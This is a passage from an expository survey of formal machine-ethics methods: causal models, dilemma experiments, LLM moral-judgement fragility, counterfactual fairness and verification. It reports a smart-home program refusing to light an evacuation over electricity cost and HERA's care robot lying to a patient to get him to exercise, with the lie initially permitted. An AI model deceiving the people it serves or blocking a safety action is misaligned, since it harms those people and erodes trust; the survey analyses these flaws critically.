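A missing cap cannot set fire to powder, but it made Mark seem more of a cause until people saw the two versions together. Güver and Kneer conclude that a desire to blame distorts causal judgements, which fits the results for the two irrelevant rules well. However, the effect of the smoking ban mostly remained when people compared the versions, and only about a third of participants rated Mark the same with and without the ban. The experiments give designers a reason not to copy people's causal judgements wholesale, but they don't show that relevant norms should play no part.

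A normality ordering can reproduce the mistake. Suppose that each unusual or improper feature of a situation adds 1 to its rank, and that Mark always smokes at festivals. We can ignore the powder, which is the same throughout. Without the cap rule, what happened has rank 0. A situation in which he does not smoke has rank 1, which is too high for the test to use, so his smoking is not a cause. With the cap rule, his missing cap raises the rank of what happened to 1. The Halpern–Pearl definition also lets us change other variables, so we can now consider a situation in which he wears the cap and does not smoke. That situation also has rank 1 and nobody gets hurt in it, so his smoking becomes a cause.

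Halpern and Hitchcock's 2013 version avoids this result because its ordering leaves some situations incomparable. Each of the two situations is more typical than the other in one respect and less typical in another, so neither counts as at least as normal as the other. The seemingly technical choice between ranks and a looser ordering therefore determines, in this case, whether a broken dress rule can make someone the cause of an injury.

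### Whether causation should depend on norms

Halpern and Hitchcock expect readers to object that norms make causation subjective, socially constructed, value-laden, context-dependent and vague. They accept all of this for actual causation, a more specialised idea that people use after the event to assign responsibility. They call it "the wrong place to look for objectivity" and claim objectivity only for the equations. Hitchcock and Knobe argue that nobody needs actual causation for prediction or rational deliberation. They think its purpose is to identify what to correct, which in Billy's case is one doctor's forgetfulness rather than the habits of the other 99.

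Halpern and Hitchcock also deny that a normality ordering can be chosen arbitrarily. It needs defending just as a choice of variables does, and many of the norms come from the law. If a seat belt weaker than the legal standard breaks in a fatal crash, a court could judge the belt a cause of the death. If the belt met the standard and broke under extreme force, people would blame the circumstances of the accident. For a designer, this defence limits the problem to programs that assign responsibility after the fact. A program that only forecasts outcomes needs no normality ordering, and neither does one that applies HERA's but-for version of double effect.

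Realists about causation reply that what caused what is a matter of fact, and that norms should come in only when we ask who is to blame. The legal philosopher Michael Moore holds that causation relates events, which he understands as changes in something's state. On his view, if a homeowner's flowers die in hot weather while she is away, the heat caused their death and the neighbour's failure to water them did not. Kacianka and Pretschner similarly define causes as purely technical and use normality to define responsibility and blame, but without adopting Moore's view of omissions.

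Keeping the steps apart makes double counting easier to avoid, but it doesn't remove the norms. If omissions are never causes, the doctor who forgot Billy did not cause his illness, and a program needs some other basis for blame. If omissions are causes whenever acting would have helped, all 100 doctors are causes, and the program needs a norm in the next step to clear 99 of them. Some theories meant to be more objective also keep a notion of what is normal. *Causation, Production, and Dependence* seeks a causal relation that does not depend on the choice of model, but its models still specify which values are defaults and which are deviations. Those defaults need not be moral. Halpern and Hitchcock suggest that someone with Moore's view could treat a system's initial state as its default.

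### Whether formal models make value judgements easier to find

Bonnemains and colleagues would keep using formal methods despite this long list of biases, because they think these methods locate subjectivity more precisely than natural language does. Their drone case is good evidence for this. Two officers who argue about whether the harm to civilians is "proportionate" might agree on every comparison between individual facts and never discover that they combine those comparisons differently. The encoding makes this difference explicit, because they have to choose between two short formulas for combining the comparisons.

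The dead flowers are another example. Some philosophers say the neighbour's failure to water them was not a cause because no omission is. Others call it a full cause, a cause of a secondary kind, or a cause only if the neighbour was supposed to water them. Halpern and Hitchcock can represent all four positions with the same equations and different normality orderings. This shows that the parties can agree about how flowers, heat and water interact and still differ over what is normal, but it doesn't settle the dispute.

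The claim is weaker for judgements the designer never wrote down. The crash model has no line about the road layout for a critic to question, and the drone's encoding has none about warning the civilians. Someone has to think of these things first, and formal notation does little to help.

Ordinary language would have been safer in the smart home case. If someone had told a human caretaker to turn on the lights and get everyone out, the caretaker would hardly have refused because light costs money. The program refused because its encoding combined that cost with a strict formal rule. The formal encoding also let Dennis and Fisher trace the refusal to one number and consider where else to put it, but they did this only after the program had refused. The printed listing also wrongly omits safety from the house's intentions, an error that a reader is unlikely to notice until they work through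 condition 3.

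## What experiments show about missing and changed details

A human caretaker would get everyone out of the burning house because people fill in what an instruction leaves out. Experiments show that they also do this with the ethical cases that psychologists write, so many participants judge a somewhat different case from the one they read. Researchers who use a trolley problem state the options and outcomes and assume that participants will judge the case as written, much as a program evaluates a case as encoded.

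### What people add to a dilemma

Shou, Olney and colleagues (2020), in *Impact of uncertainty and ambiguous outcome phrasing on moral decision-making*, gave 84 people 18 dilemmas in which killing one person saves five. After choosing the morally better option, participants estimated how likely the stated outcomes were. The texts described what "will" happen under each option, so anyone who accepted them should have answered 100% every time. Only 13.6% of answers put the chance that the five would survive at 100%, and only 37.8% put the chance that the one would die at 100%.

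The doubts also differed between cases. The table gives average estimates for the switch case and for the companion case, in which the agent pushes someone off a footbridge.

| | Switch | Footbridge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Five survive if the agent acts | 83.6% | 68.5% |
| One dies if the agent acts | 80.3% | 86.4% |
| One survives if the agent does not act | 78.2% | 86.8% |
| Five die if the agent does not act | 77.1% | 74.5% |
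| Participants who chose to act | 55% | 24% |

In both cases as written, acting saves a net four lives. Participants' estimates imply that it saves, on average, about 2.5 lives at the switch and 1.4 on the footbridge, assuming the five live or die together. Researchers treat the two cases as having the same consequences, but participants expected different ones. Someone who doubts that a falling body would stop a trolley has a reason not to push that has nothing to do with using a person as a means.

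These doubts explain only part of the difference. Saving 1.4 lives is still a gain, so a participant who held the average beliefs and counted only expected deaths would push. The type of dilemma also predicted people's choices even after Shou and colleagues accounted for all four estimates.

Shou and colleagues tested whether participants had adjusted their estimates to justify choices they had already made. They repeated four of the dilemmas with a third option, which was either so good that nobody needed to defend killing or not killing, or so bad that it was irrelevant. The estimates did not change significantly.

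In a second study, 272 people judged eight dilemmas. About half read that the outcomes "will" happen, and the others read that they had a "100%" chance. The "100%" wording increased support for killing from 35.5% to 43.3% in the footbridge dilemma and from 78.3% to 82.1% in the switch dilemma. In Shou and colleagues' example, this wording also changed "the individual will die" to a chance of "one death", which sounds less personal, so certainty may not account for the whole increase.

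In the earlier paper *Decisions in moral dilemmas*, Shou and Song (2017) also linked people's choices to their beliefs about outcomes, using two cases similar to the switch and the footbridge. In *Intuitive Probabilities and the Limitation of Moral Imagination*, Ryazanov, Knutzen and colleagues (2018) ran seven studies with 968 participants and found that people replaced even explicitly stated outcomes with their own estimates. The researchers suggest that features such as intention may affect moral judgements partly by changing how likely the outcomes seem.

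This matters to designers who check a program against human verdicts, because the encodings of the switch and footbridge cases in earlier sections treat every outcome as certain. A program that permits the switch and forbids the push agrees with most people, but most of them may have been judging a case with uncertain outcomes. The agreement is therefore weaker evidence for the encoding, and for the doctrine of double effect, than it appears. The experiments do not show which outcomes a designer should treat as uncertain, since participants' estimates can also be wrong.

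### Other details that change people's judgements

*Judging the morality of utilitarian actions* (Kusev, van Schaik and colleagues, 2016) found that people were more likely to choose the option that saved more lives, and chose it faster, when the text fully described the actions and their consequences. Kusev and colleagues suggest that incomplete descriptions may have caused the slow decisions that earlier researchers attributed to emotion interfering with reasoning.

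Plausibility has a similar effect. *Deontology and Utilitarianism in Real Life* summarises findings that people are less willing to break a moral norm when a dilemma's options and their consequences are implausible. It adds that nobody can say which judgements are less biased, because the dilemmas have no correct answer. In a triage experiment described in *Contextualizing sacrificial dilemmas within Covid-19 for the study of moral judgment*, making the action more plausible changed what people said they would do but not what they judged to be right. A designer who wants to match human responses therefore has to choose between the two.

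People must also infer what the agent intends, which most stories don't state. Levine, Mikhail and Leslie (2018), in *Presumed Innocent?*, complain that many theories of moral judgement either ignore this step or assume a solution without evidence. HERA's modellers do much the same when they list the intentions by hand.

When a changed detail should affect the verdict, people may not respond to it as a program would. In *Trolley Problems Reimagined*, Nelkin, McKenzie and colleagues describe a plan that is certain to kill some people and save others. When it killed 99 to save 100, most participants were confident that the agent should not carry it out. They were about evenly split when it killed one to save two, and most were in favour when it killed one to save 100. A program that adds up lives, as in HERA's fifth condition, gives the first two plans the same total of one net life saved.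 In a further experiment, people gave nearly identical answers for killing one to save two, 10 to save 20 and 100 to save 200, although the net lives saved are 1, 10 and 100.

Nelkin and colleagues think people may follow *threshold deontology*, the view that a person's rights give way once enough is at stake. Whether or not they do, the participants seem to have used the ratio of deaths to lives saved, and a sum does not contain that ratio. Adding a variable would not fix the mismatch, because the encoding already includes both numbers. The mismatch does not show that the sum is wrong, because people's judgements may be mistaken.

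### Whether causal structure predicts difficulty

Kuhnert, Lindner and other researchers connected with HERA tested whether the structure of their models corresponds to anything in human judgement. Their paper, *Perceived Difficulty of Moral Dilemmas Depends on Their Causal Structure*, compares the trolley case, the boat case and a pregnancy case in which doctors can save either a woman or her unborn triplets. The trolley and pregnancy models have the same equations and differ only in the number of people at risk. Under the Pareto principle, neither option dominates the other in these two cases, but in the boat case, throwing the big passenger overboard dominates refraining.

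Kuhnert and colleagues predicted that people would find the trolley and pregnancy cases equally hard and the boat case easier. They showed 60 people each pair of cases and asked which decision was harder, given the aim of saving lives.

| Pair | Chose the first as harder | Chose the second as harder |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pregnancy and trolley | 30 | 30 |
| Pregnancy and boat | 38 | 22 |
| Trolley and boat | 44 | 16 |

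The results fit the prediction, but the evidence is limited. Kuhnert and colleagues report the 38–22 split as significant at the 5% level, but an exact two-sided test gives a p-value of 0.052, just above that level. The 44–16 split is much stronger evidence. Kuhnert and colleagues also modelled a hijacked plane with the same structure as the boat but did not test it, so the boat was the only example of an "easy" structure. The boat case differs from the others in content as well as in its equations, and the instruction to save lives may have made throwing someone overboard seem a more obvious option.

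The study suggests that people notice a feature captured by the three-variable model of the boat, that one man is doomed whatever happens. It doesn't show that the model is complete, because participants compared difficulty and did not say whether the crew may throw him overboard. The model's verdict on that question changed when a "man overboard" variable was added.

### Small edits and language models

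Language models make it possible to test thousands of changed descriptions. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) used 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. One language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, edited each post in 11 ways. Four others, GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B, then judged who was at fault: the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one. These four models could also ask for more information. The table shows how often five of the edits changed a verdict.

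| Edit | Verdicts that changed |
| --- | --- |
| Remove one background sentence | 7.9% |
| Change a trivial detail, such as the weather | 6.9% |
| Add an irrelevant sentence | 8.1% |
| Retell in the first person without the forum's slang | 21.3% |
| Retell in the third person | 27.3% |

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva treat the first three results as mostly noise, because the models' verdicts also varied between runs in 8.3% of cases when nothing had changed. But that figure probably overstates the noise in these results, because it includes every case in which any of three runs differed, whereas each figure in the table compares one new run with the majority of three. By chance alone, one run should differ from the majority only about a third to two-thirds as often as three runs fail to agree. Small edits therefore probably change a few verdicts.

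The low figure for removed sentences is weak evidence about omissions in general, because Gemini had to choose a sentence that seemed non-essential. An encoding that leaves out who is allergic to a vaccine omits a more important detail. Fragility also varied greatly with the original verdict. Across all the edits, 54.0% of "no one at fault" verdicts changed, compared with 8.9% of verdicts against the other party, so an average over many cases is a poor guide to how stable the verdict is in a close one.

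In one post, a man had tried to talk his girlfriend out of drinking tea because caffeine makes her anxious. Three of the four models at first blamed nobody. When the edit replaced his closing question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", three blamed him. It isn't clear that this was a mistake, since the fact that he sees no fault in his behaviour may be evidence about that behaviour. A researcher who calls a change irrelevant needs a view about what is relevant, and so does the designer of an encoding.

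Changing how the researchers asked for a verdict changed more verdicts than the small edits did. Asking for the explanation before the verdict changed 22.8% of verdicts on unedited posts, and moving the same instructions to a different part of the prompt changed 22.5%.

### Newer models and larger changes

*Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans, 2026) tested nine models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, as agents in three simulated workplaces. In one, a support agent has to decide whether to recommend an upgrade to a confused elderly customer on a small pension. The researchers wrote five paraphrases of each scenario and combined them with five levels of stakes, so they could separate the effect of the stakes, which should matter, from the effect of the wording, which should not. They ran each model 100 times on every combination.

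For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the share of runs with a given decision differed by as much as 99 percentage points between paraphrases at the same level of stakes. The largest gap for GPT-5.4 was 97 points, and eight of the nine models had at least one gap of more than 50 points. These are worst cases from only three scenarios, and a full paraphrase changes much more text than a new detail about the weather, so they don't contradict the low average rates for small edits. But they show that a model can almost always give the same answer to one version of a case and the opposite answer to another.

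The models mostly handled the relevant change better. As the price of the upgrade rose from a trivial fee to half the customer's monthly pension, the share of runs in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended it fell from 96% to 2%. Libert and colleagues also added facts that settled each dilemma, such as permission from everyone concerned, but some models ignored them. In a scenario about a financial service's data policies, Claude Sonnet 4.6 kept disclosing details after being told that the internal documents contained errors and that the customer would rather read the policy online.

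Whether a detail matters can also depend on the question. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) describes a test in which six models considered whether a witness should report a crime. The 1,296 prompts varied how serious the crime was and how close the witness was to the offender. When asked whether reporting was right, each model had a median yes rate above 90%, and the relationship made little difference. When asked whether people do report, the models said yes much less often if the offender was a friend or relative. Omitting the relationship from an encoding would therefore make it a much less accurate model of the answers about what people do, but would have little effect on how well it models the answers about what is right.

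None of these figures estimates how often a hand-written encoding gives the wrong verdict. HERA always returns the same verdict for the same encoding, and it does not take the English text as input. A second encoding that seems equivalent plays the role of a paraphrase, such as the smart-home model with the cost of electricity moved to a separate variable. Language models' instability would directly affect formal reasoners only if language models wrote the encodings.

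### Rubrics for relevant factors

A changed verdict shows that something made a difference, but not whether a model identified what it should have. *MOREBENCH* (2025) tests this more directly, using 1,000 moral scenarios and 23,018 grading criteria written by 53 experts in moral philosophy. Each scenario has at least 20 criteria, which a second expert reviewed. Each criterion has a weight, from −3 for a critically harmful feature of an answer to +3 for a critically important one, so an answer can lose marks for what it includes as well as what it omits.

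The largest group of criteria, "Identifying", covers whether the reasoning recognises the relevant moral considerations and its underlying assumptions. Fourteen models met 52.7% of these criteria on average, from 32.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 69.1% for a large Qwen3 model. In one failure, Gemini 2.5 Flash didn't mention the patients when considering whether to use AI for mental health assistance. A designer who left the patients out of a causal model would make the same mistake.

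The scores measure the reasoning a model wrote down or, for some commercial models, only a summary of it. A model that assumed a factor without stating it would lose marks. Longer reasoning also has more chances to meet a criterion. Another language model graded the reasoning, with imperfect accuracy. To check the criteria, two groups of experts wrote strong arguments for opposite conclusions about the same 30 cases. Their arguments scored almost the same, 0.53 and 0.55, so the criteria do not seem to favour one conclusion.

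This is encouraging for anyone who wants to check an encoding, because it suggests that people can partly agree on what is relevant without agreeing on the verdict. But the two experts who wrote and reviewed each list may have left out something relevant, so a model could meet every criterion and still miss it.

### When the bias can be calculated

Research on discrimination by algorithms offers something the other experiments don't: a way to calculate how much an omitted factor could matter. It uses the same structural equations as the models in earlier sections. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, call a prediction about a person *counterfactually fair* if it would have been the same had that person belonged to a different group, with their background factors unchanged. In symbols, for a person with features *x* in group *a*, and for any other group *a′*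 and possible prediction *y*,

P(Ŷ under A ← *a* is *y* | X = *x*, A = *a*) = P(Ŷ under A ← *a′* is *y* | X = *x*, A = *a*)

where Ŷ is the prediction and A is the protected attribute, such as race or sex. The test requires a causal model, because changing someone's group may also change their test scores, income or address.

Suppose a university admits applicants by test score, and we want to know whether this is fair to speakers of a minority language. Half of the applicants grew up in the city, where schools add 10 points to a score. In the city, 80% of applicants speak the minority language, compared with 20% in the countryside. The test's wording costs every minority-language speaker 6 points. The average scores are then:

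| | Majority language | Minority language |
| --- | --- | --- |
| City | 70 | 64 |
| Countryside | 60 | 54 |
| All applicants | 62 | 62 |

Where people grew up affects both their language and their schooling. In a model that includes this variable, each minority-language speaker would have scored 6 points more if they had grown up in the same place speaking the majority language, so the admissions rule is unfair to all of them. A modeller who records only language and score misses this, because minority-language speakers' better schooling makes the two groups' average scores equal. The modeller concludes that language has no effect on the score and declares the rule counterfactually fair.

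The hidden advantage is the value of a city school multiplied by the difference between the groups' city shares: 10 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 6 points, which exactly cancels the penalty. Someone without data on where applicants grew up could still set limits on this advantage. If city schools add at most 10 points and the shares differ by at most 0.3, the equal averages could hide a penalty of up to 3 points.

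Kilbertus, Ball and colleagues (2019) developed a general version of this reasoning in *The Sensitivity of Counterfactual Fairness to Unmeasured Confounding*. In their models, each variable equals some function of its causes plus an error term for everything left out. The method has four steps:

1. Assume that the error terms are independent, meaning there are no hidden common causes, and build a predictor that is counterfactually fair under that assumption.
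2. Now let the error terms be correlated, up to a limit that the analyst chooses.
3. Refit the causal model with that correlation and work out what each person's features would have been in the other group.
4. Put those features into the original predictor, measure how much its predictions change, and search for the correlation within the limit that changes them most.

The result is a worst-case bound, such as "if the hidden correlation is no higher than 0.2, changing group would change the prediction by at most this much". This treats causal sufficiency as a matter of degree rather than a yes-or-no question, which is more useful when the model is known to leave things out. Choosing the limit on the correlation still takes outside knowledge, because data that didn't reveal the common cause can't be used to estimate its strength.

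Designers cannot apply this method unchanged to most hand-written ethical encodings, because it needs data on many people, a numerical prediction and some idea of how the hidden factor acts. The boat case has no data, and its verdict switches from permitted to forbidden instead of changing by degrees. A designer can still ask how large an omitted effect would have to be to change the verdict. When HERA's fifth condition gives a total of 9, for instance, omitted harms would have to add up to at least 9 for the plan to fail that condition. The condition on harmful means has no such margin, as the smart home example showed. The method also cannot detect a missing value judgement. For example, whether the 6-point penalty is unfair may depend on whether the course requires fluency in the majority language.

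### Whether a group can be a variable

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020) raise a deeper objection in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* They argue that some protected attributes cannot be separate variables. A causal model assumes that we can change one mechanism and leave the others alone, and they think this misdescribes categories such as sex and race. In their view, social roles, expectations and forms of treatment are part of what it is to be a woman in a given society, not simply effects of a separate fact called "sex". A diagram with an arrow from "sex" to "choice of course" therefore already assumes a particular view of what sex is.

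The objection resembles the rule that different variables should stand for distinct things. If Hu and Kohler-Hausmann are right, we may not be able to change a person's sex in a model while keeping fixed all the things that partly make it up. The language example has a milder form of the problem. If part of belonging to the minority community is growing up in certain districts and going to their schools, then "the same applicant from the other community, with the same schooling" may not describe a clear possibility. The 6-point figure depends on treating language and place as separable.

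One reply is to choose a narrower variable. Researchers can change the name on a CV and send otherwise identical copies to employers. This measures how employers respond to a name, which is often what a discrimination case needs. It doesn't measure how race or sex affected a person's schooling, income and health before they applied. If an encoding uses the narrow variable but labels it "race", readers are likely to think it covers more than it does.

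## How an encoding can be checked and revised

Many checks would miss a misleading label such as "race" because it is not a logical error. These checks test whether a program meets its specification, without testing whether the specification describes the world accurately. A designer who worries about completeness should therefore ask whether each method could reveal a factor that nobody wrote down.

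### Checking every case the model allows

*Formal verification* uses mathematics and logic to establish that a system meets its stated requirements. In *model checking*, a widely used form of formal verification, a program checks every possible run of a formal model of the system to see whether a logical property holds. If the program finds a run in which the property fails, it returns that run as a counterexample.

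Dennis and Fisher distinguish two kinds of property that a designer might check. The first concerns the reasoner, such as whether it always chooses the least bad option according to its principle. The second concerns the rules. To check these, the designer specifies a scenario, decides what the right action would be and checks that the system chooses it.

Dennis and Fisher's example of the first kind is a robot that works near a person and some dangerous objects. When the person seems to be heading for danger, a planner suggests places where the robot could intercept them. A separate program, the governor, chooses among these options using the three laws of robotics from Isaac Asimov's fiction. Under these laws, a robot must not injure a human or let one come to harm through inaction. It must obey human orders unless they conflict with the first law, and it must protect itself unless that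 conflicts with the first two. Dennis and Fisher know that the laws have serious shortcomings and use them only as a test code.

To check the governor, the researchers isolated it and gave it every possible ranking of two or three tasks. Under each law, either task in a pair could be better, or the two could be equally good. Three tasks make three pairs, so there are up to 27 combinations for each law. The model checker confirmed, for example, that the governor chose a task that broke the third law only when every other task broke the first or second.

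This proves that the governor applies the laws in the right order. It does not cover the rankings, which in normal use come from a simulator. If the simulator classified a hot stove as safe, the proof would still hold and the person could still get burnt. Dennis and Fisher add that the check did not test whether the chosen preferences match the values of the people concerned.

Checks of the second kind can expose a bad rule. In another example, an uncrewed aircraft must make an emergency landing. Its principles forbid, from most to least serious, harming people, harming animals, damaging itself and damaging property. It may be able to land in a field with people, in a field with overhead power lines, on an empty public road or in an empty field. The checker went through every combination of available plans and confirmed, for instance, that the aircraft lands on the road only when no empty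 field is available.

However, each plan comes with its violations already listed. Hitting the road and hitting the power lines both count as property damage, so the ranking treats them alike. If the lines supply a hospital, hitting them could harm people, but testing every combination of the four plans would not reveal this. The check is exhaustive only over the facts somebody listed. A tester is more likely to discover the gap before running the checker, when they try to write a scenario about the hospital and find no variable for it.

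### Encodings that change with context

Some omissions arise because a value that is right in one situation is wrong in another. In *Verifiable Machine Ethics in Changing Contexts*, Dennis, Bentzen and colleagues let an encoding change with its context. For each context, the designer writes a logical formula, called a *guard*, and an update that changes part of the encoding whenever the guard is true.

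In the paper's simplest example, a smart home checks every ten minutes whether to turn off any light that is on. Having the lights off is always worth 1, because it saves electricity. Poor visibility is worth −10 during the day and evening and 0 at night, when people don't need to see. The house turns a light off if the total is above 0.

| Context | Lights off | Poor visibility | Total | Turn the light off? |
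| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Day | 1 | does not arise | 1 | yes |
| Evening | 1 | −10 | −9 | no |
| Night | 1 | 0 | 1 | yes |

With only these contexts, a parent who gets up at night to look after a sick child will be in the dark within ten minutes. The fuller case study solves this problem with a separate context for people who are awake at night, but only because the researchers thought of it. Their program also evaluates guards under the closed-world assumption, which carries the same risk as in the vaccine case.

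Contexts can also overlap. Dennis and colleagues require that two contexts that can hold at the same time never give the same consequence different utilities. They leave open what to do when contexts do conflict.

Since users may change the contexts while the system is running, Dennis and colleagues use model checking to confirm that certain requirements survive any sequence of contexts. In their case study, the requirement is

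□(B(fire) → ◇D(evacuate))

which means that whenever the agent believes there is a fire, it eventually attempts an evacuation. The checker proved this for a utilitarian agent and for one that applies Kant's rule about means and ends. If a user's change broke the requirement, the counterexample would show in which situation.

The formula also has omissions. "Eventually" sets no deadline, so a house that waited until the stairs had burnt down would satisfy it. So would a house with a broken smoke detector, because the house would never believe there was a fire. People have to write both the requirement and the encoding, and the checker cannot detect omissions in either.

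### Spreading belief over several models

A designer who is unsure which encoding is right can give the robot several. Lindner and colleagues extend HERA to allow this and demonstrate the extension on a problem called "cake or death", in which a robot does not know whether it should bake people a cake or kill three of them. The robot considers four models, one for each combination of a cake worth 1 or −1 and three deaths worth 3 or −3, and initially gives each a probability of 0.25.

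The robot then watches how people react. It assumes that praise has a likelihood of 0.8 if the thing praised is good and 0.2 otherwise, and condemnation a likelihood of 0.8 if the thing condemned is bad and 0.2 otherwise. After each observation, it multiplies each model's probability by the likelihood of that observation under the model, then rescales the results to add up to 1.

| | Both bad | Only cake good | Only deaths good | Both good |
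| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At first | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| After praise for a cake | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| After condemnation of a death | 0.16 | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.16 |

The robot works out how confident it should be that an action is permissible by adding up the probabilities of the models in which its moral principle permits that action. After both observations, the utilitarian principle and the principle of double effect each give 0.80 for baking and 0.20 for killing. The Pareto principle gives 0.96 and 0.36, since it often permits both. On its own, the praise for the cake leaves a utilitarian robot's confidence in baking at 0.50, because if cakes and deaths are both good, three deaths are still worth more than a cake.

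The same method could handle a disputed variable. If a designer assigned probabilities of 0.7 to the original boat model and 0.3 to the one with "man overboard", HERA would output 0.7 confidence that double effect permits the throw. This result is more informative than a single verdict, but someone must first think of the second model. The four cake models differ only in their utilities, and Lindner and colleagues leave uncertainty about causes and intentions to future work.

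Updating can't find the true model if it is not among the candidates, because an unlisted model has a probability of 0, and multiplying 0 by any likelihood gives 0. The robot can also become confident in a wrong model. Suppose cakes are good for most people and bad for diabetics, and the robot bakes for both. All four models give a cake one fixed value. With the likelihoods above, each instance of praise multiplies the odds that cakes are good by 4, and each condemnation divides them by 4, so only the difference between the two counts matters. After 100 instances of praise and 97 condemnations, the odds are 64 to 1, so the robot is about 98% sure that cakes are good, although almost half of the reactions were negative.

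In the same data, the robot saw 97 condemnations in 197 reactions, but it should have seen only about 39 if cakes were simply good. A designer who compared these two numbers would know that the models were missing something, though not that the missing factor was diabetes. The updating rule does not make this comparison, so someone has to add it as a separate test.

*Towards Developing Ethical Reasoners* (Upreti, Ciupa and Belle, 2025) outlines a framework that assigns probabilities to the circumstances of a case instead of to whole models. In a hospital, these circumstances might include the patient's critical condition and the patient's history of heart disease. The probabilities must add up to 1, which leaves none for a circumstance that isn't on the list. This requirement is also odd because circumstances like these two can both be present.

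### Looking back from each possible outcome

Even with the right model, a designer may not know which outcome will follow an action. In *Uncertain Machine Ethical Decisions Using Hypothetical Retrospection*, Kolker, Dennis and colleagues (2023) implement the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson's procedure for such cases. The decision-maker imagines looking back after each possible outcome and asks whether the choice was defensible given what was known when it was made.

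In Hansson's example, someone can have an apple or toss a coin for a free holiday in Hawaii. A person who tosses the coin and loses gets nothing, but can still defend the choice because an even chance of the holiday was worth far more than an apple. A person who takes the apple has passed up that chance, so the procedure recommends tossing the coin.

Kolker and colleagues turn this into a contest between arguments. For every outcome, the program constructs the argument that the action leading to it was acceptable. An outcome of another action defeats this argument if, by some moral principle, that outcome is better and the other action also had better prospects beforehand, so bad luck alone is not enough to defeat an argument. The program chooses an action with no defeated arguments. If there is none, it chooses the action most likely to lead to an outcome whose argument is undefeated.

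The test case is an automated university library. A student starts revising the night before a test, and the borrowing records show that all the other students took out the same book. Recommending it would use their data without permission. If the library recommends the book, there is a 60% chance that the student uses it. The chance of passing is 70% with the book and 30% without it, so a recommendation raises the chance of passing from 30% to 54%. There is also a 5% chance that the other students find out.

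| What counts | Expected value of recommending | Expected value of ignoring | Choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Passing is worth 1 | 0.54 | 0.30 | recommend |
| Others finding out is also worth −1 | 0.49 | 0.30 | recommend |
| Others finding out is worth −5 instead | 0.29 | 0.30 | ignore |

The choice changes when the value of others finding out falls below −4.8. Kolker and colleagues also combine the first row with a ban on misusing data. Every outcome of recommending the book breaks the ban and is defeated by an outcome that does not. Ignoring the book is defeated only if the student fails, which has a probability of 0.7. The undefeated outcomes have a total probability of 0.3 for ignoring the book and 0 for recommending it, so the program ignores the book.

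In Hansson's procedure, the decision-maker looks for what is missing by searching for the probable developments that would be hardest to defend. Most of these methods have no such step. Kolker and colleagues' program takes the possible outcomes as given, though Kolker and colleagues suggest that a planning algorithm could generate these outcomes in future.

The library case shows why the search matters. Kolker and colleagues explain that the other students may feel unfairly treated, because someone who waited for a recommendation gets the same credit as those who found the book themselves. But the encoding only records whether they find out, so it gives no weight to unfairness that nobody discovers. It also omits the option of asking the other students for permission.

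### Questions that challenge the description

Another way to check an encoding is to have people challenge it. Atkinson and Bench-Capon, in *Addressing Moral Problems Through Practical Reasoning*, treat a proposed action as an argument with a standard form: in these circumstances, we should perform this action, which will bring about new circumstances, which will realise a goal, which will promote a value. They list 17 *critical questions* that an opponent can ask about it. Some are about the values, but most are about the description of the case, such as whether the circumstances are as stated, whether the action is possible and whether it has side effects.

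HERA's care robot, for example, lies to Mr Smith. In this form, the argument is that he lacks motivation, so the robot should lie to him. He would then exercise and become healthy, which would promote his welfare. The table gives seven of the questions in shortened form, with invented answers.

| Critical question | Possible answer | What the model lacks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Are the circumstances true? | He avoids exercise because his knee hurts | a variable for his knee |
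| Will the action have the stated consequences? | He may not believe the robot | a way for the lie to fail |
| Is there another way to realise the goal? | A neighbour would happily walk with him | another action |
| Does a side effect demote the same value? | Worrying about the robot keeps him awake | a link from the false belief to his health |
| Does a side effect demote some other value? | He finds out and stops trusting the robot's medicine reminders | a variable for trust |
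| Will other agents play their part? | His daughter may tell him the truth | a second agent |
| Is the value legitimate? | He would rather live as he likes than be healthier | a value for his own choices |

One answer can change a verdict. The utilitarian principle originally permitted the lie because lying totalled 4 and refraining −5. But exercise might not make Mr Smith healthy while his knee is bad, a possibility none of the earlier methods would have suggested. In that case, the lie produces a false belief and no improvement, for a total of −1 − 5 = −6. Refraining still totals −5, so the principle now forbids the lie.

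The questions work because they draw attention to a particular part of the description, even when the answer isn't in the model yet. Someone must still know the answer or be willing to ask Mr Smith. The questions would not have helped much with the smart home, where the designers had the relevant facts but attached a penalty to the wrong variable.

In Atkinson and Bench-Capon's example, Hal, a diabetic, has lost his insulin and will die unless he breaks into Carla's house and takes hers. Carla is also diabetic and will need to replace it. The model records whether each of them has insulin, has money and is alive. If their lives count equally and life matters more than money, Hal should take the insulin unless neither of them has any money. In the story, Hal has no time to buy insulin, but the model's description of what agents can do appears to let him. Researchers who built a simulation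 had to add an attribute for whether insulin was on sale, to stop the program from generating spurious arguments.

Running the model exposed a fact that was in the story but missing from the encoding. This check worked because people who knew the story could see that the arguments were wrong. If the story itself had left out a fact, such as a hospital next door, the simulation would probably have looked sensible.

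A program can also apply the critical questions, but they then reveal much less. Atkinson and Bench-Capon, in *Value-based Argumentation*, express each question as a test on the formal model. "Is the action possible?" becomes a check that the action is on the model's list of actions, and "Is the value legitimate?" becomes a check that the value is on its list of values. The search for alternatives covers only listed actions. These tests can find a mistake in an argument but not a gap in the lists. Wyner, Atkinson and Bench-Capon, in *Model Based Critique of Justifications for Action*, point out more generally that the form a computer system's critique can take depends crucially on the underlying model.

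It is therefore better for people to ask the questions, perhaps with a program to keep the discussion in order. Atkinson, Bench-Capon and McBurney's *Computational Representation of Practical Argument* sets out a protocol for such dialogues about proposed actions. Kolker and colleagues borrow the idea of critical questions but exclude disputes about the facts, since all their arguments draw on one shared set of information. This makes moral disagreements easier to isolate, but it removes the questions most likely to expose an omission.

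### Corrections from people who see the verdicts

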